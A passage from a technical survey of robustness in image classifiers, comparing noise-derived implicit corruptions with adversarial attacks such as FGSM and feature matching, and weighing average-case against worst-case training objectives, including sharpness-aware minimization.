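The first term measures how far the mean output on the new image xᶜ is from the stochastic output on the original image x, and is zero when they match. The difference xᶜ − x is the implicit corruption. The second term penalizes its squared L2 norm, with a weight λ that the user sets.

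A one-dimensional case shows how λ works. Suppose the mean output rises by a for every unit of change in the input, and the stochastic output differs from the mean output by Δ. The best change is then

δ = aΔ / (a² + λ)

With a = 2 and Δ = 1, the change is 0.5 when λ is 0, which closes the gap completely. At λ = 4 it is 0.25 and closes half the gap, and at λ = 96 it is 0.02 and closes 4% of it. A smaller λ penalizes distance from the original image less, so the search finds a larger corruption that gives a better match.

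The size of the corruption also has an upper limit for any network. When the image is unchanged, the objective equals ½‖f_Z(x) − f̂(x)‖², and the best xᶜ can't give a higher value. Its distance from x is therefore at most ‖f_Z(x) − f̂(x)‖/√λ. If the two outputs differ by 0.5, the L2 size of the corruption is at most 0.5 for λ = 1 and at most 5 for λ = 0.01.

This search is less demanding than the one for dropout. Bouthillier and colleagues tried to match thousands of hidden activations, whereas Trinh and colleagues match only the final output, which for CIFAR-10 is ten numbers, so there is no conflict between layers. But with 3,072 pixel values to adjust and only ten numbers to match, many images will usually fit about equally well, and the penalty picks one close to the original.

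### Two networks with different amounts of noise

Trinh and colleagues expected noise to protect a network against corruptions. They reasoned that training forces the network to classify an image correctly despite the noise, so its stochastic outputs for that image form a cloud of mostly correct answers. A real corruption, such as fog, shifts the mean output. If the new mean lies inside the cloud, the network should still classify the image correctly. More noise makes a larger cloud, which should cover more corruptions.

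To illustrate this, they trained two small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Each used only the multipliers sˡ, with a single Gaussian as the posterior. The standard deviations of the multipliers started at about 0.16 in one network and 0.32 in the other. The noise shrank during training in both, but the network that started with more noise also ended with more.

They then used principal component analysis to plot each network's last-layer outputs for one image in two dimensions. An ellipse contained 99% of the stochastic outputs. They also plotted the mean output for the same image under each of the 95 benchmark corruptions. Most of the mild corruptions fell inside the ellipse for both networks. A large share of the severe ones fell inside it only for the noisier network.

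The plots are consistent with the explanation but are a weak test of it, partly because all the points belong to one image. A larger ellipse also covers more points whether or not the noise resembles the corruptions, and a point inside the ellipse in two dimensions can be far outside the cloud in the others.

Results for the whole test set are more substantial. Over 25 training runs, the noisier network had a lower average cross-entropy loss at every severity of real corruption. But it also had a lower loss on clean images, which have no corruption to cover. Part of its advantage could therefore come from better general training or from less overconfident probabilities, which reduce the loss even when the predicted classes stay the same.

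In the final experiment, Trinh and colleagues had each network generate eight implicit corruptions for each of 1,024 test images, at several values of λ. They measured the loss of both networks on both sets of corrupted images and repeated this ten times. Each network did only slightly worse on its own corruptions than on clean images, even when the corruptions were severe. Each did worse on the other network's corruptions than on its own. The noisier network handled the less noisy network's corruptions better than the less noisy network handled the noisier one's.

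A footnote calls the experiment a proof of concept and says more work is needed to establish whether the results hold in general. In their conference slides, Trinh and colleagues asked whether a network is robust to its own corruptions and answered "Yes! (in this small experiment)".

### Robustness to one's own corruptions is nearly guaranteed

That answer follows almost entirely from how the corruptions are made. If the match is perfect, f̂(xᶜ) equals f_Z(x), and the mean output on the corrupted image has exactly the same loss as the stochastic output on the original image. Averaged over the noise, this loss is

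E_Z[ −log f_Z(x)_y ]

where f_Z(x)_y is the probability of the true class y. Apart from its sign, this is the first term of the variational objective, so training already minimises it on the training images. So a network that has trained well will do well on its own implicit corruptions, provided that its noisy outputs are also good on test images.

Even the slight rise in the loss is predictable, because the mean output averages probabilities, and the negative logarithm of an average is never larger than the average of the negative logarithms. Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.9 under one noise draw and 0.7 under another. The losses are 0.105 and 0.357, which average 0.231. The mean output gives the true class a probability of 0.8, for a loss of 0.223. Corruptions that reproduced the two draws perfectly would therefore raise the average loss by 0.008, regardless of how they changed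 the pixels.

In practice the two outputs do not match exactly, but the predicted class can stay correct despite a fairly large mismatch. It can change only if the L2 distance between the outputs is at least the difference between the top two class probabilities, divided by √2. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05, this threshold is 0.60. A larger λ worsens the match by keeping the image closer to the original, but the network usually classifies the original correctly.

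This argument doesn't depend on the size of the corruption in pixels, so it explains why the networks could withstand even severe corruptions derived from their own outputs. The search only targets images on which the mean output is close to an output that was probably correct already. The experiment confirms that gradient descent finds such images, and that noisy outputs remain mostly correct on images the network hasn't trained on. Neither finding is much evidence of how the networks handle corruptions from other sources.

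### What the exchange of corruptions adds

Exchanging corruptions between the networks avoids this circularity, because an image that matches one network's stochastic output needn't produce any particular output in the other, which has different weights and was trained with different noise. The test could therefore have failed, so the noisier network's better result is some evidence that its robustness extends beyond its own noise.

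The comparison was probably uneven, though. Trinh and colleagues compared the networks at equal values of λ and did not report the size of the resulting corruptions. In the one-dimensional formula, the corruption is proportional to Δ, the gap between the stochastic output and the mean output. More internal noise usually widens this gap. Unless the noisier network was also much more sensitive to its input, it would have produced larger corruptions at the same λ, and the test would have been harder for the less noisy network. The noisier network also started from a lower loss on clean images.

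A fairer test would scale both sets of corruptions to the same L2 norm and report how much each network's accuracy falls from its accuracy on clean images. Including random noise of the same norm would show whether implicit corruptions are a useful test or whether any small change to the image ranks the two networks in the same order.

### Matching outputs does not reproduce fog or blur

Larochelle wanted to see what the inputs recovered from dropout look like and whether people could make sense of them. For node-based networks, Trinh and colleagues show the implicit corruptions of one CIFAR-10 image, which become stronger as λ falls. Nothing in the loss makes these corruptions resemble damage from a camera or the weather, because the first term depends only on the output and the second only on the total size of the change. Fog smoothly brightens a whole region and blur removes fine detail,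 but a corruption could have the same effect on ten output values without doing either.

A similar search shows that two images can match deep in a network and still look very different to people. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started from white noise and adjusted it by gradient descent until a network's activations at a chosen stage matched those for a natural image. Matching one stage also matches all the later ones, so the network assigns the resulting image, called a model metamer, to the same class as the natural image. People then sorted metamers from ten image classifiers into 16 categories. They did worse the later the matched stage was, and were close to guessing at the latest stages, where many of the metamers looked like noise.

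Implicit corruptions start from a real photograph and are penalised for departing from it, so the object in them may well remain recognisable. If it does, that is due to the penalty rather than the match. Similarly, when Feather and colleagues added a smoothness penalty to their own search, metamers of the same standard network became easier to recognise. Adversarial training of the network also made its metamers more recognisable, while training on random changes of the same size did not.

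Inferring robustness to real corruptions from robustness to implicit ones therefore needs other evidence. In 2022, Trinh and colleagues wrote that robustness to the implicit corruptions "indirectly leads to robustness against real corruptions", and added a term to the training objective that keeps the internal noise from shrinking. Their 2024 paper explicitly lists this inference as an assumption, called transferable robustness. It assumes that a model can become more robust to real corruptions by training on other changes that are easier to simulate. They support it with earlier work in which training on images with Gaussian noise also improved performance on other kinds of corruption. This makes the assumption plausible for some simulated changes, but testing whether it holds for noise inside a network requires measuring accuracy under real corruptions, which a search for matching inputs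 cannot do.

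## Do the two kinds of perturbation solve the same optimisation problem?

FGSM and the search for implicit corruptions solve different problems. FGSM is meant to find the change to an image that most raises the loss on the true label. The search for implicit corruptions is meant to find a change that reproduces an output the network has already given under internal noise, and it never uses the label. Both keep the weights fixed and follow gradients with respect to the input, but so do several other methods, some of which are much closer to implicit corruptions than FGSM is.

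### An earlier attack with a size penalty

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r that makes a classifier f assign an image to a chosen wrong class l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with all pixels staying between 0 and 1

The condition on the class makes this hard to solve directly, so they moved it into the objective and minimised

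c‖r‖ + ℓ(ω, x + r, l)

They used L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates curvature from past gradients, and repeated the search with different values of c until they found the smallest change that worked. The paper specifies the smallest successful c, but c multiplies the size of the change, so the largest successful c should give the smallest change. For AlexNet, the root-mean-square change averaged about 0.0065 per pixel over 64 images.

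*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) restates this objective with the squared L2 norm. In that form, both the objective and the implicit corruption loss of Trinh and colleagues add a mismatch between the output and a target to a penalty on the squared size of the change. Replacing the loss on the wrong class with ½‖f_Z(x) − f̂(x + r)‖², and c with λ/2, turns the attack's objective into the corruption loss. The 2013 attack is therefore a better comparison than the fast gradient sign method, which sets a hard limit on the size of the change and takes a single step.

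A penalty and a hard limit can produce the same perturbation. If the penalised search finds its true minimum, the result is also the best match among all changes of that size or smaller, so some hard limit would have produced it. In practice, though, a fixed ε sets the same size limit for every image, while a fixed λ allows larger changes where the gap between the outputs is larger.

### Copying the representation of another image

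Attacks need not involve a label at all. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, took a source image x and a guide image x_g, usually of something else entirely. They altered the source until its activations φ at a chosen layer resembled those of the guide:

minimise ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x_g)‖² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 10/255

They tested this on CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, by matching the activations of a late layer for 100 random pairs of images. The altered images looked almost unchanged to people, but the network never gave one the label of its source, and in 95% of cases gave it the label of the guide.

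The layerwise origin-target synthesis (LOTS) of Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, solves a similar problem with plain gradient steps. It repeatedly moves the image down the gradient of

½‖t − φ(x)‖²

where t is the target, and stops when the activations are close enough. The target can be any vector of the right length. In one experiment on face recognition, Rozsa and colleagues used the average activations over several photographs of a person, which need not match those of any single photograph. In another, they used the final probabilities as φ and a vector with a 1 for the wrong person as t, which makes LOTS an ordinary attack on the label.

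The search for an implicit corruption is a feature-matching attack of this kind. Its φ is the mean output f̂, its target is the stochastic output f_Z(x), and a squared L2 penalty limits the size of the change. The main difference is that Trinh and colleagues match the network's stochastic output for the same image, which is usually correct, while Sabour and colleagues match the activations for an image of a different object, so a successful attack usually changes the label.

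Finding an input change that matches a draw of the internal noise is only weak evidence that the noise simulates a corruption. Sabour and colleagues could bring an image most of the way to the activations of an unrelated photograph, so it is unsurprising that a search can reproduce a modest shift caused by noise. Their feature-matching method even worked on networks with random weights. At the same late layer, with the limit at 10/255, it left 26% of the original distance in a random network and 12% in the trained one. It was less reliable on small images, such as those in MNIST and CIFAR-10, where they sometimes had to allow visible changes.

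### Worst-case changes without a label

Ignoring the label doesn't prevent a method from looking for the worst case. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, looked for the change that moves the network's predicted probabilities furthest from their current values:

maximise KL( p(·|x) ‖ p(·|x + r) ) subject to ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε

They then trained the network to keep its predictions steady under this change, which doesn't require labelled images. On CIFAR-10 with only 4,000 labelled images, the method gave a test error of 14.87%, compared with 18.56% for training with random changes of the same size. On MNIST with all the labels, its error was 0.64%, compared with 0.79% for adversarial training under an L∞ limit and 0.71% under an L2 limit. These are errors on clean images, so they don't measure robustness.

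FGSM's shortcut fails here because the divergence has its minimum, zero, at r = 0, so the gradient at the original image is zero and gives no direction. Miyato and colleagues therefore use the second-order approximation ½rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The best r is then the dominant eigenvector of H, scaled to length ε. To estimate it, they move the image a tiny distance in a random direction and take the gradient there. Doing this once was enough in their experiments.

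The approximation also changes how the effect grows with ε. For logistic regression, *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) estimates the largest divergence as ½p(1 − p)ε²‖w‖₂², where p is the predicted probability of class 1. Doubling ε quadruples this estimate but only doubles the rise in loss that FGSM predicts.

Kim, Choi and Kim (2019) pointed out in *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* that the sign of an eigenvector is also arbitrary. They try both signs and keep the one with the larger divergence. They proved that in a two-class logistic model, for small ε, this choice moves the image towards the decision boundary. An attack on the label moves a correctly classified image the same way, but it moves a misclassified image away from the boundary, because moving towards it would lower the loss.

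Unlike FGSM, implicit corruptions therefore don't use the label or search for the worst case. The table compares the problems, where δ is the change to the image.

| Method | Problem | Reference for the output | Limit on the change | Usual search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | maximise ℓ(ω, x + δ, y) | true label y | ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε | one step along the signs of the gradient |
| Attack of 2013 | minimise c‖δ‖ + ℓ(ω, x + δ, l) | chosen wrong label l | penalty | L-BFGS |
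| Feature matching | minimise ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x_g)‖² | activations for another image | ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 10/255 | L-BFGS |
| LOTS | minimise ½‖t − φ(x + δ)‖² | any target t | no fixed limit; stops at a match | repeated gradient steps |
| Virtual adversarial training | maximise the divergence of p(·\|x + δ) from p(·\|x) | the network's own output | ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε | gradient at a random nearby point |
| Implicit corruption | minimise ½‖f_Z(x) − f̂(x + δ)‖² + (λ/2)‖δ‖² | the network's own noisy output | penalty | gradient descent |

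### Both changes pass through the same Jacobian

A first-order approximation shows more precisely what FGSM and implicit corruptions share. The derivation below does not appear in Goodfellow et al. or Trinh et al., although Trinh et al. use the same kind of approximation to trace a real corruption forward through the layers.

Assume that the outputs are logits and that both methods work on the mean output. Let J be the Jacobian of the mean output at the original image. For a small change δ,

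f̂(x + δ) ≈ f̂(x) + Jδ

The FGSM step is then

δ = ε sign( Jᵀ(p − e_y) )

For the implicit corruption, write d = f_Z(x) − f̂(x) for the shift that the noise causes in the output. The search minimises

½‖d − Jδ‖² + (λ/2)‖δ‖²

Setting the gradient to zero gives (JᵀJ + λI)δ = Jᵀd, which can be rearranged as

δ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ + λI)⁻¹d

For CIFAR-10, J has ten rows and 3,072 columns, so JJᵀ is only a ten-by-ten matrix. With one input and one output, the formula reduces to the earlier aΔ/(a² + λ).

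Each row of J is the gradient of one logit and can be viewed as an image. Multiplying a vector of ten numbers by Jᵀ adds up these ten images, using the numbers as weights. Both methods therefore build their changes from the same ten images, but they use different weights, and FGSM then keeps only the signs of the sum.

FGSM takes its weights from the label, while the implicit corruption takes them from the noise. In the earlier three-class example, FGSM's weights p − e_y are (−0.33, 0.24, 0.09), which lower the true logit and raise the others. For the implicit corruption, one draw of the noise might give d = (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1) and the next (0.2, −0.1, −0.1), and the second favours the true class. The noise can also raise all the logits equally. This leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the search will still alter the image to reproduce that shift.

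When λ is large compared with JJᵀ, the implicit corruption is approximately Jᵀd/λ. For an attack on the label under an L2 limit, the best step is proportional to Jᵀ(p − e_y), with no sign function applied. Unless the ten rows of J are linearly dependent, the two directions agree only if d is a positive multiple of p − e_y.

This result is exact for the first step of a search that starts at the original image. That step is along Jᵀd for any λ, because the penalty's gradient is zero at the original image. The first LOTS step has the same direction if its target is f_Z(x), though its length may differ.

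The stochastic outputs average to the mean output by definition, so d averages to zero over the noise. To first order, the implicit corruptions of an image and their effect on the loss therefore also average to zero, whereas FGSM's first-order effect on the loss is never negative.

Dropout is a partial exception. In Bouthillier and colleagues' version of the search, the mask sets some activations to zero without scaling up the rest, so the target is on average weaker than the noise-free activations and d doesn't average to zero. This bias doesn't depend on the label either.

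### What the inverse matrix does

For small λ, the factor (JJᵀ + λI)⁻¹ can change the pattern considerably. Suppose one unit has the gradient (1, 0) and another has (0.8, 0.6), and the target is to lower the first by 1 and leave the second unchanged. The simple choice Jᵀd is (−1, 0), which lowers the first unit by 1 but also lowers the second by 0.8, because their gradients overlap. At λ = 0 the formula gives (−1, 1.33), which leaves the second unit unchanged but has an L2 size of 1.67 instead of 1.

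This may explain a result from Bouthillier and colleagues. They trained autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct their input, and switched off one of the five most active hidden features at a time. They then searched for the digit image that would have the same effect. The search damaged the feature in the image, rather than simply erasing it, so that other features covering the same region kept their activations. A step along the gradient of the missing feature alone would generally have changed those activations too.

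### A worked example with one score

Suppose a linear classifier has 100 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and gives an image from the positive class a score of w·x = 1. An FGSM step with ε = 0.05 moves each input by 0.05 against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by 0.005 per input, or 0.5 in total.

Now let internal noise multiply the score by 0.7, so that d = −0.3. The squared weights add up to 1, so the formula becomes

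δ = −0.3w / (1 + λ)

At λ = 0, every input moves by 0.03 against the sign of its weight, which is the FGSM pattern at three fifths of the size. The patterns match only because all the weights have the same magnitude. At λ = 1, each input moves by 0.015, which reproduces half of the drop.

If the noise multiplies the score by 1.3 instead, d is 0.3 and every input moves in the opposite direction, so the implicit corruption makes the classifier more confident in the right answer. The table shows the logistic loss for each case. It assumes that 45 of the weights are positive and 55 are negative, which affects only the last row.

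| Change to the image | Shift per input | L2 size | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.313 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Implicit corruption, score × 0.7 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.403 |
| Implicit corruption, score × 1.3 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.241 |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.05 | about 0.05 | about 0.5 | typically 0.95 to 1.05 | typically 0.300 to 0.327 |
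| Brightening every input by 0.3 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.403 |

The first-order effects of the two implicit corruptions cancel, but their losses average 0.322, slightly more than the original 0.313, because the loss is a curved function of the score.

As in the earlier linear example, random noise moves the score much less than an FGSM step of the same size, here by about 0.05 instead of 0.5. Szegedy and colleagues measured a similar gap in real networks. In a small MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units, adversarial changes with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, about five times as large, left accuracy at 95%.

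Implicit corruptions are more like FGSM than random noise in how they change the pixels. The size and direction of the change in output are random, but the pattern of pixels follows the gradients. A small implicit corruption can therefore have a large effect on the output, even though nobody chose it to do harm.

### The size penalty selects the pattern

The last row of the table shows the effect of brightening every input, a crude version of a real corruption. Because more weights are negative than positive, brightening lowers the score to 0.7, the same score that the noise produced. But the brightening is ten times larger than the implicit corruption and looks quite different.

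If the search's only target were the score of the brightened image, it would return −0.3w, the smallest change that produces that score, instead of the brightening. Any change that doesn't affect the score, however large, could be added to −0.3w and the result would still match the target, but the penalty removes all such changes. The search could therefore lose most of what makes a picture look foggy or blurred.

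A different penalty would give a different answer. Suppose the search penalises δᵀMδ instead of ‖δ‖², where M is a matrix that makes rough patterns costly. The linearised solution becomes

δ = M⁻¹Jᵀ(JM⁻¹Jᵀ + λI)⁻¹d

and M⁻¹ smooths the gradient patterns before the search combines them. The noise in the network and its effect on the output are the same as before, but the image that supposedly represents the noise has changed.

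Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) showed this on a larger scale in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, where they searched for images whose activations match those of a given photograph. They found several different reconstructions from the same 1,000 activations at the end of a network, so the activations alone didn't determine what the image looked like. To get natural-looking results, they added penalties that favour smooth images with a plausible range of brightness.

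### Where the linear formulas fail

The linear formulas hold only while the Jacobian stays roughly constant. Sabour and colleagues tested this for feature matching by replacing the network with its linear approximation at the source image and solving the same problem. The distance to the guide's activations never fell below 80% of its original value. With the real network, it fell at the same layer to 32% with a limit of 5/255 and to 12% with a limit of 10/255.

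One reason is that rectifier units switch on and off as the image changes, and every switch alters the Jacobian. At the late layer, only 12% of the units active for either the source image or the altered one were active for both. For the 2013 attack, which targets only the label, the figure was 39%. Implicit corruptions usually have a nearer target than the activations of an unrelated photograph, so the approximation should hold better for them, but nobody appears to have measured by how much.

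The linear approximation is least reliable when λ is small. If some combination of outputs changes by only 0.01 per unit change in the input, then reproducing a shift of 0.1 at λ = 0 requires an input change of size 10. The Jacobian at the original image gives little information about the network's behaviour that far away. The severe corruptions in the experiment with two networks come from these small values of λ.

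The network in that experiment ended in a softmax layer, which adds another source of error. If the search matches probabilities instead of logits, the Jacobian gains the factor diag(p) − ppᵀ, which is close to zero when the network is confident. For example, with two classes, if the probability of the first falls from 0.99 to 0.90, the difference between the logits drops by 2.4. The linear formula gives 9.1, so it would make the corruption almost four times too large.

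## Does training on random noise minimise the same loss as training on worst-case noise?

Training on random noise minimises an average over perturbations, while adversarial training minimises a maximum. For a network with weights ω, the two losses are

- expected loss: E over images (x, y) of E over random δ of ℓ(ω, x + δ, y)
- worst-case loss: E over images (x, y) of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(ω, x + δ, y)

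Training on random noise and training on worst-case noise both average the loss over the training images. They differ only in that, for each image, the first averages the loss over perturbations and the second takes the maximum. Dropout and variational Bayes also minimise expected losses, although their noise acts on hidden units or weights instead of pixels. Each draw of this internal noise gives one altered image when converted into an implicit corruption, so training on these corruptions would still minimise an average.

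### What small perturbations add to each loss

Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and H for the matrix of second derivatives. For a small change δ,

ℓ(ω, x + δ, y) ≈ ℓ(ω, x, y) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Suppose the noise is independent in each pixel, with mean zero and variance σ². Then g·δ averages to zero, and only the curvature term remains. An attacker picks the direction in which the slope raises the loss, so the first-order term survives:

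- average: ℓ + (σ²/2) tr(H)
- maximum: ℓ + ε‖g‖ + terms of order ε²

Here tr(H) is the sum of the second derivatives, one per pixel. The norm of g is the L2 norm if the attacker has an L2 limit, and the sum of absolute values under the L∞ limit of the fast gradient sign method. Halving the perturbations cuts the noise term to a quarter and the attack term to a half. The average loss can fall below the clean loss where the loss curves downwards, but the maximum loss never can.

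For the earlier linear classifier, with 100 weights of ±0.1 and a score of 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 raises the loss by 0.00025 on average. An FGSM step of size 0.05 raises it by 0.16, more than 600 times as much.

Even so, the two terms penalise related properties of the network. In a network of rectifiers, the logits are linear in the input near almost every image. If the noise is too small to leave that linear region, cross-entropy loss gives

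tr(H) = tr( Jᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J )

where J is the input Jacobian and p the vector of predicted probabilities. The label doesn't appear. But the same number results from drawing a label at random according to p, computing the squared L2 norm of g for that label, and averaging over draws. So if the predicted probabilities match the real frequencies of the labels, training on noise penalises about σ²/2 times the average of ‖g‖², and adversarial training under an L2 limit penalises ε times the average of ‖g‖. Both push the network towards a smaller Jacobian, in different proportions. An image with a gradient ten times as large as another's counts ten times as much in adversarial training and a hundred times as much in noise training.

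Christopher Bishop's *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (1995) is the classic source for the link between noise and a gradient penalty. For a network with one output f and squared error ½(f(x) − y)², the noise adds

(σ²/2) [ ‖∇f‖² + (f(x) − y) ∇²f ]

where ∇²f is the sum of the second derivatives of f. The second part can be negative. Bishop showed that it drops out near the minimum, because there f(x) equals the average of y for that input. What remains is a penalty on the squared gradient of the output, which is a form of Tikhonov regularisation. The result covers small random noise with mean zero, added to the inputs of a network that has enough flexibility and data to learn that average. It has no bearing on the maximum over a set of perturbations.

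Similar expansions exist for noise inside the network. Multiplying a hidden activation h by noise with mean 1 and variance σ² adds (σ²/2)h² times the second derivative of the loss with respect to h. This approximation should be fair for the node-based networks of Trinh and colleagues, whose multipliers started with standard deviations of about 0.16 and 0.32, but it is poor for dropout at a rate of one half, where the multiplier's standard deviation equals its mean.

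### Norms between the average and the maximum

The average and the maximum are the two ends of a single family of losses, as Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021) showed in *Robustness between the worst and average case*. For each image, they take the q-norm of the loss over the random perturbations,

( E over δ of ℓ(ω, x + δ, y)^q )^(1/q)

and then average over images. At q = 1 this is the expected loss. As q grows, the largest losses count for more and more, and at q = ∞ the norm equals the largest loss on the set that the noise covers.

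If nine of ten equally likely perturbations have a loss of 0.1 and the tenth has a loss of 2, the norm is 0.29 at q = 1, 0.64 at q = 2, 1.59 at q = 10 and 2 at q = ∞. If the bad perturbation instead has a probability of one in a million, the norm is only 0.50 at q = 10 and 1.74 at q = 100. The rarer the bad perturbations are, the larger q must be for the norm to come close to the worst-case loss.

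Computing the norm for a real network is difficult at large q, because it depends mostly on a few high losses that random sampling almost never finds. Rice and colleagues start with ordinary random perturbations, then use gradients to shift the sampling gradually towards perturbations with higher losses. They estimate the norm as the geometric mean of the losses along the way. They applied this method to networks trained in the standard way, on random noise and on PGD examples. The noise was uniform within an L∞ limit of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.03 for CIFAR-10. The last column is the loss under a PGD attack.

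| Dataset and training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| CIFAR-10, random noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |
| MNIST, standard | 0.043 | 0.160 | 1.420 | 4.456 | 11.649 |
| MNIST, random noise | 0.032 | 0.088 | 0.692 | 2.133 | 7.363 |
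| MNIST, PGD | 0.039 | 0.048 | 0.101 | 0.187 | 0.270 |

On both datasets, the network trained on random noise has the lowest loss at q = 1, and the network trained on PGD examples has the lowest loss at q = 100 and above. On CIFAR-10, the order changes between q = 10 and q = 100. Each kind of training does best on the loss it minimises, as one would expect if minimising the two losses leads to different weights.

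Even q = 1,000 is far from the worst case. If a single image had the values in the row for standard training on CIFAR-10, and the estimate at q = 1,000 were exact, perturbations with a loss above 16 would make up less than 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ of the allowed set. The true share may be larger, because the sampling can miss high losses, but it is clearly too small for random draws to find these perturbations.

The gap is much smaller when the perturbations have only a few degrees of freedom. Rice and colleagues also tested flips, rotations of up to 10 degrees, slight rescaling and crops of up to 4 pixels on CIFAR-10. Training on random transformations cut the average loss from 0.45 to 0.19 and the worst loss they found from 5.63 to 2.02. Minimising the average loss can therefore also substantially reduce the maximum when random draws cover the set of possible perturbations well. Training on random pixel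 noise on CIFAR-10 reduced the loss under PGD only from 18.1 to 14.2.

Training on an intermediate norm is possible but takes a lot of computation. On MNIST, training with the new estimator at q = 1,000 gave a PGD loss of 1.646, between those of noise training and PGD training. The resulting network had an average loss of 0.024, lower than the 0.032 of the network trained directly on the average loss. So although the losses differ, training on one of them doesn't always give the lowest test value of that loss. On CIFAR-10, the number of samples needed made training much harder.

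*How to beat a Bayesian adversary* (Ding, Jin and colleagues, 2024) connects training on random noise to training on worst-case noise through a randomised attacker. The attacker draws a perturbation from the allowed ball with a density proportional to exp(γℓ), and the network minimises its average loss against these draws. At γ = 0 every perturbation is equally likely, and as γ grows the draws concentrate on those with the highest loss. In the example with ten perturbations, the average loss rises from 0.29 at γ = 0 to 0.91 at γ = 1 and almost 2 at γ = 5. "Bayesian" refers to how the attacker combines a uniform prior with exp(γℓ), while the network keeps ordinary fixed weights. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues found that this training stopped some attacks, especially randomised ones like those used in training, but was weaker overall than standard adversarial training.

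### Leaving out the worst perturbations

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, object that neither q nor a parameter such as γ has a clear practical meaning. They instead set a tolerance, such as 1%, and minimise the smallest value that the loss exceeds on at most that share of perturbations. In the example with ten perturbations, a tolerance of 10% gives 0.1 because it leaves out the single bad one. A tolerance of 5% is too small to leave it out, so the value is 2.

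This number is a quantile, so it can be below the average, as it is here (0.1 against 0.29). It is also hard to optimise, so the training algorithm uses an upper bound, the average loss over the worst share of perturbations. That average is 2 over the worst 10%, 1.05 over the worst 20%, and 0.29 over all of them, which is the ordinary expected loss. The algorithm draws random perturbations, finds a loss threshold that separates the worst of them, and updates the weights using only the perturbations whose loss is above it.

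In high dimensions, ignoring even a tiny share of perturbations changes the problem. Robey and colleagues proved this for linear classifiers on two Gaussian classes, with perturbations uniform in an L2 ball. Requiring robustness to all perturbations adds error that doesn't shrink as the number of dimensions d grows. If the classifier may fail on a fixed share of perturbations, however small, the added error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, because almost every random perturbation is nearly perpendicular to the one direction that affects the classifier's output. With 3,072 dimensions and a 1% share, the classifier has to withstand a shift of only about 4% of the ball's radius.

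The CIFAR-10 experiments used an L∞ limit of 8/255. The last column gives the percentage of test images that a network classified correctly under at least 99% of random perturbations.

| Training | Clean | Random noise | PGD | 99% of perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38 | 91.31 | 1.25 | 79.17 |
| Random noise | 94.21 | 91.15 | 1.08 | 79.19 |
| PGD | 84.38 | 84.15 | 47.07 | 82.32 |
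| Probabilistic | 93.82 | 93.77 | 0.71 | 88.55 |

Probabilistic training did best under random noise and worst under PGD. A model can therefore be correct on 99% of the perturbations around an image and still have almost no resistance to an attacker. Plain noise training made no real difference here, even under random noise. On MNIST, probabilistic training reached 26.03% accuracy under PGD, compared with 5.23% for noise training and 94.45% for PGD training. Lowering the tolerance improves accuracy under attack but reduces clean accuracy.

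### Worst-case noise in the weights

Variational Bayes usually puts its noise on the weights, and the worst-case counterpart of that noise has its own method, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). It minimises

max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L(ω + v)

where L is the training loss and v is a change to the weights. A single step, v = ρ∇L/‖∇L‖, approximates the maximum. This is the L2 counterpart of FGSM, applied to weights. SAM then computes the gradient at ω + v and uses it to update the original weights ω. (The variant ASAM scales the perturbation to the size of each weight.)

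Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, point out that this update ignores how v changes with ω, so SAM minimises the worst-case loss only approximately. Adversarial training makes the same approximation when it treats its perturbation as fixed. Chen and Zhou suggest that this approximation works because the gradient at the shifted weights points more accurately towards the nearby maximum than the gradient at ω does.

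At a minimum of the training loss, the gradient with respect to the weights is zero, so the first-order term disappears from the worst-case loss as well as from the average over random noise. Random weight noise then adds σ²/2 times the sum of the eigenvalues of the second-derivative matrix, and SAM adds ρ²/2 times the largest one. The random-noise penalty is the same for a loss with one eigenvalue of 10 and nine of zero as for a loss with ten eigenvalues of 1, but SAM's penalty is ten times larger for the first. Training doesn't generally drive the gradient with respect to an individual image to zero, so for pixels the first-order difference between random and worst-case noise remains.

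The family of losses between the average and the maximum has a version for weights too. Li, Zhou and Bilmes (2024), in *Tilted Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, minimise

(1/t) log E over v of exp( t L(ω + v) )

which is the average loss over weight noise as t approaches zero, and SAM's loss as t goes to infinity if the noise is uniform on the ball. For small t it is approximately the average plus t/2 times the variance of the loss. The slope cancels in the average but not in the variance, so it returns as soon as t is above zero. Li and colleagues also measured the average loss in the neighbourhood of SAM's solutions and found it higher than around their own. Training for the worst case had therefore not minimised the average.

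### SAM as a relaxation of the Bayesian loss

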